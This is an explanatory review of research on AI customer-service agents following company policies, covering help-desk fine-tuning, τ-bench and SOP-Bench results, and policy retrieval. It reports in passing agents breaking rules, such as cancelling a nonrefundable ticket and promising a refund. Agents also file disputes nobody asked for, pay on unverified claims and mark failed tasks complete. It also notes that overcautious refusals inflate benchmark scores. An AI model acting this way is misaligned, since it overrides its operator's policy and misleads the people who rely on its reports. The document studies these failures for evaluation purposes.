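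The study concerns a university computing help desk, whose users are researchers with problems such as failed jobs or full storage. The assistants answered single questions and did not act on any system, so the study tests the quality of advice and cannot show whether an agent would carry out a refund procedure in the right order.

Before training, the researchers excluded the largest of their three ticket archives, which held 19,714 tickets from 2016 to 2023. Many of these tickets concerned retired hardware and documentation that no longer existed, so a model trained on them could have learned obsolete answers. The researchers used only tickets from 2023 onwards. They could update the documentation assistant simply by fetching the current pages again and rebuilding the index.

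They tested both assistants on 400 held-out tickets, after removing questions that closely resembled any in the training data. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the staff's rewritten resolution. The table also includes a system that merged the two assistants' answers, an assistant that searched the training tickets, and Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning.

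| System | Correctness, average | Correctness, Qwen | Correctness, Gemma | Completeness | Helpfulness | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on tickets | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 3.57 | 76 |
| Search of current documentation | 2.78 | 3.18 | 2.38 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 154 |
| Merged answer | 2.66 | 3.00 | 2.32 | 2.63 | 3.20 | 112 |
| Search of the training tickets | 2.86 | 3.15 | 2.58 | 3.11 | 3.42 | 184 |
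| Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning | 2.87 | 3.34 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 3.66 | 255 |

The fine-tuned model has the highest average for correctness, but almost all of its lead over documentation search comes from Gemma's scores. Qwen scored the two about equally, and scored the model without fine-tuning slightly higher than either. That model also received the highest average for helpfulness, even though it had no access to the tickets or the documentation, so the helpfulness scores are hard to trust. The judges also tended to rate longer answers as more complete, although they were instructed not to treat length as a merit.

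The scoring also favoured the fine-tuned model. The judges checked whether an answer was consistent with the staff's resolution, and the fine-tuned model had learned from thousands of resolutions rewritten in the same way. Many resolutions involved changes to accounts, allocations or storage that only staff can make and no user guide describes. If a user ran out of storage and staff raised the limit, sound advice from the guide on freeing up space could still score badly. The documentation assistant also declined to answer 19 questions that the guides did not cover. On BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference text, the fine-tuned model led 0.27 to 0.02, partly because it had learned to write in the same style.

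The training and test tickets also came from the same years, so the study does not test what happens when the right answer changes after training.

Matching staff answers is a more reasonable standard at this help desk than for refunds. A resolved ticket may contain a fix for a specific error that no guide mentions, and that fix was a good answer if it worked.

Combining the two assistants produced answers that were less correct on average than either assistant's own, even though each assistant was clearly better on some questions. The fine-tuned model scored at least a point higher on 144 questions, and documentation search did on 44. The merged system sent each technical question to both and had a language model combine their answers, preferring the documentation wherever they disagreed on a concrete fact such as a command or a web address.

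The preference for documentation explains part of this failure. The merged answer was closer to the documentation assistant's in 78% of cases, even though that assistant scored lower on average. But merging also lowered scores on questions where documentation search was clearly better, from 3.52 for the documentation assistant's answers to 2.64 for the merged ones. On 30% of all questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the worse of the two originals.

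Returning one of the two answers unchanged worked better. Always choosing the answer that the judges had rated more correct would have raised the average to 3.41, but a live system doesn't have those ratings. A simple statistical selector averaged 3.19 and a language model selector averaged 3.08, so neither improved on the fine-tuned model alone. The help desk's staff had not finished rating the answers when the study came out, and their ratings could change the ranking.

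### What staff conversations teach well

Transcripts also contain skills that are hard to write into a policy. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. Access to the tool increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

The tool's developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on conversations between customers and staff, labelled with outcomes such as whether the staff member had resolved the problem and how long it took. They also gave more weight to chats by top performers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this helped the tool learn, for example, when to ask a clarifying question and how to calm a tense conversation. The least skilled fifth of staff resolved 36% more issues per hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth showed no significant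 gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. One would expect these results if the tool mainly passed on the best staff's habits to everyone else.

Those outcome labels do not show whether staff followed procedure, and skipping a check makes a chat shorter. Staff at this company also had a reason to hurry. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour or resolution rate made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. To train an agent to follow its policy, a company would also need to label which chats complied.

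The tool shortened chats most, by 14%, when the topic was moderately rare (between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity). It shortened chats about payroll, taxes and account access, which made up half of all chats, by about 10%, and the rarest tenth of chats by 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool helped less with the most common problems because staff already knew how to handle them, and less with the rarest because it had too little data on them.

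The study does not show that a model trained on transcripts can handle rare procedures by itself. It measured how long these chats took, not whether staff gave the right answer. When the tool had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion and the staff member continued alone. Staff followed only 38% of its suggestions on average, whereas an agent that talks to customers directly has no staff member to reject a bad reply. The tool also gave staff links to the company's technical documentation, which may have been especially useful for less familiar problems.

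The company's products and support questions were also fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where things change quickly, such a tool could promote outdated practices from its training data. The best staff also followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Since their chats were used to train the tool, later versions might have fewer new solutions to learn from.

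### Training on selected conversations

Another way to avoid copying mistakes is to keep only good conversations. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to handle complaints. Their conversations came from seven language models, rather than staff, talking to simulated customers. They kept those that scored at least 3 out of 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how fair the outcome was. After checking the replies by hand, they had 5,125 training examples. In a second stage, they trained the model on 1,018 pairs of better and worse replies.

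The small model's average score, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 2.95 to 3.47 after the first stage and to 3.58 after the second. As agents in the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.47 and GPT-5 scored 3.44. The goodwill credit the small model offered as an apology fell from an average of $86 to $45. Untrained agents often offered money before they understood the complaint. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, did so in its first reply in 92% of conversations.

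The fine-tuned model still had rules in its prompt. The study's shared agent prompt limited goodwill credit to $200, set conditions for refunds and compensation, and included an example of how the company had handled a similar complaint. Ng and colleagues do not report also giving the fine-tuned model the full written procedure. The improvement shows that training on selected conversations can make an agent better at applying rules it can read, but does not show whether the agent could do the job without them.

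A separate test of the full procedure used four models without fine-tuning. Each model handled complaints with no extra guidance, with an example of a past case, with the written procedure, or with both.

| Model | No extra guidance | Past case | Written procedure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |
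| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |

All four models scored highest with the written procedure alone, and adding a past case lowered every score. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reconciling the details of one case with general instructions. The researchers developed the cases and procedures with service-industry workers, so a company's own records might give different results. The scores measure how fairly the agent handled the complaint, not whether it followed the procedure.

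## How reliably do agents follow a policy placed in their prompt?

τ-bench tests agents that have a company's whole policy in their prompt, so they don't have to search for the rules or remember them from training. Yao and colleagues built it at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents and has since released two enlarged versions of the benchmark.

The original benchmark has two imaginary companies, a retailer with 1,000 orders and 115 test tasks and an airline with 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. In each task, the simulated customer follows a hidden instruction about who they are, what they want and what they will settle for. The agent gets the company's policy and a set of tools, 15 for the retailer and 13 for the airline. Both policies require the agent to describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it, to make one tool call at a time, and to transfer customers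 to staff only when it can't handle the request itself.

### A ticket the airline will cancel but not change

In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change her flight, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one. The agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that she bought at 18:00 on 14 May. According to the policy, it is now 15:00 on 15 May.

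The policy forbids any flight change on a basic economy ticket. A more expensive ticket would not have helped Mia, because those allow a different flight but not a different destination. However, customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, and she booked 21 hours ago. The agent should therefore refuse the change, offer to cancel and rebook, and wait for her answer. In Yao and colleagues' example, she decides just to cancel, and the agent does so.

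If Mia had written four hours later, when her ticket was 25 hours old instead of 21, the agent would have had to refuse the cancellation too, unless the airline had cancelled the flight or she had travel insurance and a health or weather reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check any of this and would cancel the ticket in either case, so the rule has no effect unless the agent applies it.

### What an agent can guess without the policy

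Yao and colleagues deleted the policy text from the prompt and reran the tasks to find out how much it had contributed. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Domain | Model | With the policy | Without the policy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 4.4 points |
| Retail | GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 5.5 points |
| Airline | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 10.8% | 22.4 points |
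| Airline | GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 1.2 points |

Without the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o kept more than 90% of its retail score but only a third of its airline score. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules. The retailer's rules are close to common sense, so an agent can often do the right thing just by using the tools in the obvious way. The airline's are more arbitrary. For example, a silver member gets one free checked bag in basic economy, two in economy and three in business, while a regular member gets one fewer in each cabin. GPT-3.5's airline score fell little because it had hardly been able to use the policy when it was in the prompt.

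The retail result makes it look as if the agent guessed more than it did, because some rules remained after the document was deleted. The description of the retailer's exchange tool still included an instruction to explain the exchange and ask for a yes or no. The tool also rejected orders that had not arrived yet and gift cards with too little money on them. With the airline's tools, the agent had to do more of the checking itself. τ-bench grades only outcomes, so 56.8% is not the share of conversations in which GPT-4o followed the retailer's procedure.

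At the clothing shop, an agent without the policy would probably ask who the customer was and look up the order before paying a refund. It might even infer that there was a time limit, but it couldn't infer that silver members have six months, or that a receipt and the original packaging together override the limit. A model newer than GPT-4o might infer more of the common-sense steps, but the shop would still have to supply the numbers.

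### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 scores are out of date. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the researchers behind them. τ²-bench added a telecommunications company, where the agent solves technical problems with a customer who also has tools, and τ³-bench added banking. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) also describes corrections to the older tasks, many from Amazon's audit and several from the AI company Anthropic. Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026) has 375 tasks.

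Three leaderboards provide scores for the years since 2024. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* covers the original retail tasks, and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom* cover the newer versions. The most recent airline scores come from *τ²-Bench: Airline* by OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter labels its data for the test "verified", which indicates that it uses the corrected tasks.

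| Date | Domain | Leading model | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% |
| June 2024 | Airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% |
| Spring 2025 | Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.2% |
| May 2026 | Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% |
| May 2026 | Telecommunications | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% |
| November 2026 | Airline | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% |

These figures are consistent with Sierra's May 2026 statement that the most capable models "routinely break 80%" in all three domains. The banking tasks are much harder. When Sierra launched them, the best score was about 40%, even with the necessary documents already in the prompt.

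Policy length doesn't explain which domains are hard. The telecommunications policy is nearly three times as long as the airline policy, yet agents score highest in telecommunications. The retail and airline policies are about the same length, but agents do better at retail.

Airline scores rose from 35% to 80% partly because faulty tasks were repaired, so comparing two models on the same tasks is more informative. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model 60.3% on the 26 tasks left after Amazon's audit, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the later model 79.5%. Test conditions also affect scores. GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-5.2 but scored 80.0% on OpenRouter's version.

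Princeton HAL's accuracy and consistency scores are enough to calculate pass^k, which HAL doesn't list. The published numbers fit three attempts at each task. The consistency formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task with mixed results scores 1/9 and a task that always passes or always fails scores 1. GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.829 therefore corresponds to mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 to six. Combining these counts with the accuracy scores gives pass^k.

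| Model | Passed all three attempts | Mixed results | Failed all three attempts | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks | 46% or 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks | 69% or 73% |

GPT-5.5 improved mainly on tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed. The number of tasks with mixed results barely changed.

### The models of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's airline leaderboard listed 141 models. The top ten all scored between 78% and 80%, and the same model's score mostly varied by one to three points between runs, so their order means little. Cheap models scored nearly as well. MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 77.9% at 1.5 cents per task, compared with 39 cents for GPT-5.1.

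Price used to be a serious objection to putting the whole policy in the prompt. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid 38 cents per retail task with GPT-4o. The input text accounted for 96% of that, mainly because the policy and tool descriptions were long.

Some of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the test, since models with very different prices all score just below 80%. In OpenRouter's example, the customer asks how much they have saved. The grading software requires the exact text "23553", so an agent that answers "$23,552.50" fails. The simulated customer can also end the conversation too early or reveal its hidden instructions.

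Other features of the test make agents look better than they are. When the right response is to refuse, the software checks only that the database hasn't changed. An agent that refused every request, or immediately transferred every customer to staff, would pass these tasks, so OpenRouter warns that they inflate the scores of overcautious models.

Voice agents score lower than text agents. In March 2026, Sierra reported scores of about 85% for text agents that reason before answering and about 54% for those that don't. Voice agents scored between 31% and 51% in clear audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. The most common problem was at the first step, identifying the customer. An agent that misheard a name or an email address couldn't go on to the rest of the policy. By May, according to Barres, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text agents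 that don't reason.

### What still goes wrong

Some failures have little to do with policy. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations in which GPT-4o was at fault. In 20, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered a wrong value in a tool call. For example, it chose the wrong lamp for a customer who wanted a less bright one. In nine others, it made a decision that broke the rules. In the remaining seven, it completed only part of the request.

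Rules are hardest to apply when their conditions depend on each other, as in the airline's compensation policy. If the airline cancels a flight, the agent may offer a certificate for $100 per passenger, but only to customers with silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. If the flight is late, the agent may offer $50 per passenger, but only after changing or cancelling the reservation at the customer's request. In both cases, the customer must first complain and ask for compensation. A mistake about the customer's status, what happened to the flight or what the customer has said can lead to the wrong payment.

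Agents also fail by completing only part of a long request. The retailer's exchange tool works only once per order, so the policy tells the agent to collect all the items before using it. When one customer wanted to exchange two items, GPT-4o exchanged the first straight away and could not then exchange the second. Another customer asked the agent to correct the address on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

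Yao and colleagues also saw agents forget requests from the beginning of a conversation, which they took as a sign of weak memory over long contexts. Their cases don't show that agents lose track of policy rules in the same way, although this is plausible because the policy comes first in the context. The agent that exchanged one item too early, for example, may have kept track of the rule but planned badly.

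Agents also grant exceptions that the policy rules out. OpenRouter describes a customer without insurance who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, looked up the reservation, found all of these facts, cancelled the ticket anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it cited the 24-hour rule and refused. The policy was identical both times, so a company that tested this request once and saw a refusal could have wrongly concluded that its agent reliably follows the rule.

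Stronger models can make the less obvious mistake of doing too much. In the banking tasks, Sierra found that many models took the right actions and then added others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at stopping after the right actions.

### How much depends on the customer

Deng and colleagues varied the customer while keeping the case the same. The customer-service part of PersonaChatBench has 132 cases based on the guidelines of the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*. Each simulated customer follows a private description of how to behave. One is unsure of what they remember and wants the agent to check it, another asks for reasons, and another gets frustrated when the agent refuses.

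The study tested 20 models, many of them from autumn 2026, and their results varied widely. Gemini 3.8 completed 94.2% of the cases correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 87.7%, GPT-6 Astra 82.7% and MiniMax M3 only 22.7%. Performance on other tasks was a poor predictor of performance in customer service. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the study's coding and mathematics tests but came tenth in customer service.

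The same model could also do much better with one kind of customer than with another. GPT-6 Astra handled 125 of the 132 cases correctly when the customer was full of self-doubt, but only 95 when the customer asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues chose this example because the gap is large; averaged over all 20 models, the easiest and hardest customers were about nine points apart. Each type of customer combines several traits, so the study can't show which caused the difference.

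The agents often made the right decision but mishandled the end of the conversation. Some customers left before the agent had taken every required action. Others asked for reasons, and the agent unnecessarily transferred them to a manager. In one example, the policy required the agent to reinstate a customer's service and then close the case. Seventeen of the 20 models reinstated the service correctly but then transferred the customer to a manager. Such a mistake does the customer little harm, but a company using agents to reduce its staff's work would notice it quickly.

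By contrast, agents completed cases for customers who doubted themselves more often than for any other group, 78.7% of the time on average, but scored only 37.1 out of 100 for meeting the needs these customers expressed. These customers typically wanted the agent to check a particular fact against the account or order record. The procedure didn't always require that check, and agents often finished the case without making it.

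An insistent customer can also make an agent abandon a good answer. In one of the study's financial-advice cases, the client objected to a recommendation without offering any new facts. The models withdrew 16 of the 17 initial answers that the experts' grading scheme favoured. Financial advice leaves more room for a change of mind than a written refund rule does, but Kirgis and colleagues also found agents giving in to insistent customers on airline rules, some models far more often than others.

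### Procedures outside customer service

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could follow written procedures in 12 lines of business, from patient registration to aircraft inspection. In each of its 2,411 tasks, the agent receives a procedure, the details of one case and a set of tools, and has to return the correct result without any conversation. Industry experts wrote the procedures, and the researchers deliberately kept or added the flaws of real company documents, such as ambiguous instructions, irrelevant details and tools that do nearly the same thing.

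The best score varied by procedure, from 100% for patient registration to under 60% for checking the identity of business clients. The customer-service procedure, which the experts rated among the most complex, has 208 tasks and ten tools. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on it, at 79%, and the models averaged about 48%. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, is a year old, so current models may do better.

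The agents rarely detected their own failures. Claude Opus 4 marked every customer-service task as complete, but only 56% of its results were correct. A company can't rely on an agent like this to pass difficult cases to staff.

A model's score also depended on how the researchers set it up. They tested Claude Opus 4 in one setup where it called tools until it had an answer, and in another where it wrote out its reasoning before each call. Writing out its reasoning raised its score on aircraft inspection from 45% to 97%, but lowered its score on identity checks for business clients from 43% to 31%.

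Newer models did not always score higher. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 68.7% over all the procedures, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 63.3%. A company that changes its model therefore needs to test the agent again, even if the policy stays the same.

Nandi and colleagues suspect that long documents are harder for agents than complicated decisions. Scores averaged 84% on a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but 28% on a video-labelling procedure with only eight steps and two decision points, whose text was almost twice as long. The researchers acknowledge that the two procedures also differ in other ways. The video procedure came with 26 tools, of which the agent needed only six. When the researchers removed the other 20 and left the text unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 20.8% to 37%.

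## What is lost when the agent must first find the right document?

An agent that has to search a company's policy documents can correctly apply every rule it reads and still break one it never found. Shi and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance in the banking part of Sierra's benchmark, which came out in March 2026.

### How an agent searches

The company first splits long documents into passages, which can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose the clothing shop splits its refund procedure just after the list of refund windows. One passage then gives bronze members 90 days, and the next contains the exception for customers who kept both the receipt and the packaging. If a search returns only the first passage, the agent has what looks like a complete rule and wrongly refuses Carla. Shi and colleagues' results don't include this kind of loss, because their documents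 average only about 280 tokens and their search tool returns them whole.

Search tools mostly rank passages by words or by meaning. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the query, and more for words that are rare in the collection. It is good at finding product names, but if a customer writes "box", a passage that only says "original packaging" gets no points for that word. Embedding search compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can match different wordings. But it can also confuse the rule for silver members with the rule for bronze members, because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

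Some systems merge the two rankings. Tiwari and Kumar (2026), in *ShopEase*, use a formula called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives document d the score

RRF(d) = Σ w / (60 + rank of d),

where the sum runs over the search methods and w is the weight of each method. With equal weights of 1, a document that one method ranks first and the other tenth scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. A document that both rank third scores 2/63, or 0.0317, and comes out ahead.

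Tiwari and Kumar used these methods to match 2,632 customer queries to the right category of policy, such as refunds or shipping. Embedding search was right 85.4% of the time and keyword search only 55.7%. A weighted combination of the two did no better than embeddings alone, at 85.1%. Adding a reranker, a second model that rescores the results, lowered accuracy to between 82% and 83%. The experiment didn't check whether the system followed the policy after choosing a category.

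An agent with a search tool can write its own queries and try again if the results look wrong. In Shi and colleagues' tests, each search returned ten documents and the agent could search as often as it liked. Keyword search did as well as embedding search. Agents passed 17.0% of tasks on average with keywords, and 16.9% and 17.1% with two embedding models. Shi and colleagues expect the choice of search method to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches, which would fit the large gap in Tiwari and Kumar's results.

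Shi and colleagues also stored the documents as files and let the agent search them with shell commands, such as "grep" to find every file containing a word and "cat" to read a whole file. This raised the average to 19.2%, but only recent models that reason before answering benefited. GPT-4o did worse with the shell than with any other search method.

Shell search can also be slow. With the shell, GPT-5.2 took a median of 187 seconds to reply to each customer message, compared with 88 to 133 seconds with the other search tools. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 20 seconds with any of them.

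Most attempts to improve the search made little difference. Reranking the results, returning 20 documents instead of 10, or letting agents write notes in the file system did not significantly change the share of tasks passed. Two of the models occasionally wrote notes but never read them again.

### Why a procedure is harder to find than a fact

The agent can answer "How long do bronze members have to return a dress?" from one passage, and it can tell when it has found that passage. "Should Carla get a refund?" is harder because the answer may depend on a rule that neither she nor the agent knows about. If an exception to the 90-day rule is in a separate document, reading the rule won't give the agent a reason to search for "receipt" or "packaging".

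In an example from Shi and colleagues, a customer named Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank has a procedure for customers who want to leave, but an agent that searched only for a way to close cards might find the right tool and use it without seeing that procedure. The agent must first check the age of the account and look for open disputes, replacement cards on order and any unpaid balance. Yuki owes $75, which has to be paid first. The agent then checks whether the bank has already tried to persuade Yuki to stay in the past year, asks for the reason for leaving and records it. Because Yuki has been a customer for more than two years and objects to the fee, the agent should offer to waive it for a year.

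The simulated customer will accept the waiver but has instructions not to ask for it, so the waiver never comes up unless the agent finds the procedure.

A condition in one document can also depend on information in another. When a customer lost two debit cards, the rules for replacing each one depended on the account's tier, and GPT-5.2 had to search separately to find which tier each account belonged to. One was an entry-tier account, which required a 48-hour wait between closing the old card and ordering a new one.

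Rules from different documents can also determine the order in which the agent must handle several requests. Another customer, Jordan Chen, asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The first closure would make Jordan ineligible for the business account, because the bank refuses customers who have a closed account. Closing the checking account would leave only an account that is 12 days old, and a new savings account requires one at least 14 days old. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before closing anything, even though Jordan would rather "clean up" first.

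### The same tasks with more and less text

The imaginary bank's 698 documents total about 195,000 tokens. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured list of products and rules, and people edited it. Two reviewers who had not worked on the tasks checked every answer and confirmed that an agent could reach it using only the documents listed as necessary.

The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, with a maximum of 33. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 tools appear only in the documents, under names that end in random digits so the agent can't guess them. Grading depends on the final database, as in the rest of τ-bench.

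Shi and colleagues ran the tasks with different amounts of text available to the agent. The table gives the share of tasks that each of four of the models passed in one attempt with high reasoning effort. The search column shows results for the shell, which was the best search method for all four.

| Model | No documents | Whole collection in the prompt | Search | Only the needed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
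| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | Too long for the model | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 33.3% |

The first column shows that the agents could not guess this bank's rules. Two of the 97 tasks test whether the agent avoids making something up when it has no information, and an agent that passed only those two would score 2.1%. By contrast, GPT-4o passed more than half of τ-bench's retail tasks without the policy.

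With the whole collection in the prompt, the agent has every rule it needs but must pick out the relevant ones. GPT-5.2 passed 11.9% of tasks this way and 32.7% when the prompt contained only the needed documents, so the irrelevant text lowered its pass rate by about 21 points. Which tasks it passed was also close to random. Its pass^2, the chance of passing the same task in both of two attempts, was 2.2%, compared with the 1.4% expected if every task had the same 11.9% chance of success. Searching did better than reading everything, probably because it left out most of the irrelevant text.

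The difference between the last two columns is how much each model's score drops when it has to search for the right documents, from 7 points for GPT-5.2 to nearly 18 for Gemini 3 Pro. This may slightly overstate the difficulty of finding text, because supplying the right documents also gives the agent a hint. If the prompt includes a rule about pending disputes, the agent can infer that disputes probably matter in this case.

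Even with the right documents, the best model failed 60% of the tasks. Simulated customers were not the main reason, since people checked 194 conversations and found only 4 with a customer error serious enough to prevent success. The tasks are also long. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tasks require a median of eight database changes, all of which have to be correct. An agent that got each change right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 0.9^8, or 43%, of tasks with eight changes.

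### Finding the text and using it

Shi and colleagues evaluated the search itself by measuring document recall, the share of the needed documents that appeared in the agent's context at least once. The six agents below all used the same embedding search, so the differences in recall come from how they used it.

| Model | Searches per task | Needed documents found | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
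| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.4 | 57% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.2 | 55% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 53% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.2 | 50% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 43% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 4.3 | 28% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.2 searched twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 and found fewer of the needed documents, yet it passed more tasks. One possible explanation is that recall, the share of needed documents found, counts every document equally. An agent can find 17 of 18 documents and fail because the last one contained the exception, or miss several and still pass because they only confirmed what it already knew.

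GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 when the models had to find the documents themselves, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better when Shi and colleagues supplied all the needed documents. A company choosing between the two would therefore need to know how good its search is. The model that works better with a short policy that fits in the prompt may not work better with a large collection.

### Four common failures

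Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed conversations and then grouped the explanations. Four patterns stood out and together account for slightly less than half of the failures.

The most common type of failure, at about 23%, was searching inefficiently and making unwarranted assumptions. In one task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank also pays referral bonuses on other accounts.

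In about 14.5% of failures, the agent misjudged how products affect each other. For example, a customer wanted the highest interest on savings, and some documents advertised a higher rate for people who also took out a particular credit card. Many agents recommended that combination, although another savings account paid more without the card.

About 4% came from believing the customer too readily. In one case, agents filed a dispute and learned that it was still under review. The customer then claimed that all the disputes had been approved and asked for the money, and many agents paid without checking.

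The remaining 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the dispute has to be resolved before the agent requests the increase. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

An agent could get the order wrong because it read how to file a dispute but never found the rule about credit limits, or because it found both policies and failed to see that one affects the other. Either way, the bank rejects the increase and the database ends up the same, so the company can't tell from the score whether it needs better search or a better model. It can tell from a record of which documents the agent retrieved. According to Shi and colleagues, this customer also later makes a claim that contradicts the policy, so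 an agent that gets the order right can still fail by accepting that claim.

### Scores since March 2026

By May 2026, Shi and colleagues had tested 11 newer model variants, which could choose among keyword search, embedding search and the shell. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 37.4% of tasks in one attempt. It made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. The strongest agents also kept searching as the conversation developed. When a customer became frustrated, for example, GPT-5.5 looked up the bank's procedure for passing such cases on. Weaker agents tended to search once at the start and rely on what they found.

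GPT-5.5's pass^4 was 20.6%, about one and a half times the best launch result in the original paper. That result was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 with one of the embedding models. Sierra's blog says the figure has more than doubled since launch, but it compares 20.6% with the 9.3% that GPT-5.2 scored using the shell, the setup that gave GPT-5.2 its highest pass^1.

Scores have risen further since then. As of 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The leaderboard may not include the newest models, because Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September. These scores are also hard to compare with Sierra's, since results depend on the search tools. For the same reason, Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark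 in a UK government test library, comes with a warning that its banking scores are not directly comparable with Sierra's.

The new scores are higher than any model achieved in March, even when given the needed documents. Unless changes to the test explain the difference, the newer models must also be better at applying the documents they find. They still fail about half of the banking tasks, whereas the best agents fail fewer than one in ten retail tasks and almost no telecommunications tasks. In both of those domains, the whole policy is in the prompt.

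### Adding instructions and past corrections

A company can also combine search with a short written guide. Lim and colleagues added three files to the agent's prompt, covering how to structure the conversation, carry out banking procedures and search the collection. They tested five models on the same 97 tasks, once with the needed documents supplied and once with embedding search.

On average, the files did not increase the share of tasks passed, but their effect depended on whether the agent had to search. Lim and colleagues looked at tasks on which the agents with and without the files got different results. The agent with the files did better on 42.4% of these tasks when the agents were given the needed documents, and on 62.7% when they had to search for them. Lim and colleagues conclude that the files help by filling in what the search missed, and may distract an agent that already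 has the right text.

The files also reduced how often agents changed an account before verifying the customer's identity, but only for models that often made this mistake without the files. This suggests that a company with a large collection of documents should keep its most important procedures in the prompt and have the agent search only for details.

*Learning on the Job* describes another remedy, a searchable memory of past mistakes. After each failed banking task, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It stored the rule with the question a future agent would probably ask in the same situation. That agent could then retrieve an exception that was hard to find in the policy documents when it needed it.

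Over four rounds of the 97 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 39.7% of attempts with this memory and 24.8% without it. Mistral Large, a weaker model, passed 2.6 times as many with the memory as without it. However, each round repeated the same tasks, so an agent that failed the first time had been given the answer before it tried again. The experiment shows that agents can find and apply a correction when the same request comes back, but not that they would handle a different request under the same policy. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

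### When the search finds nothing relevant

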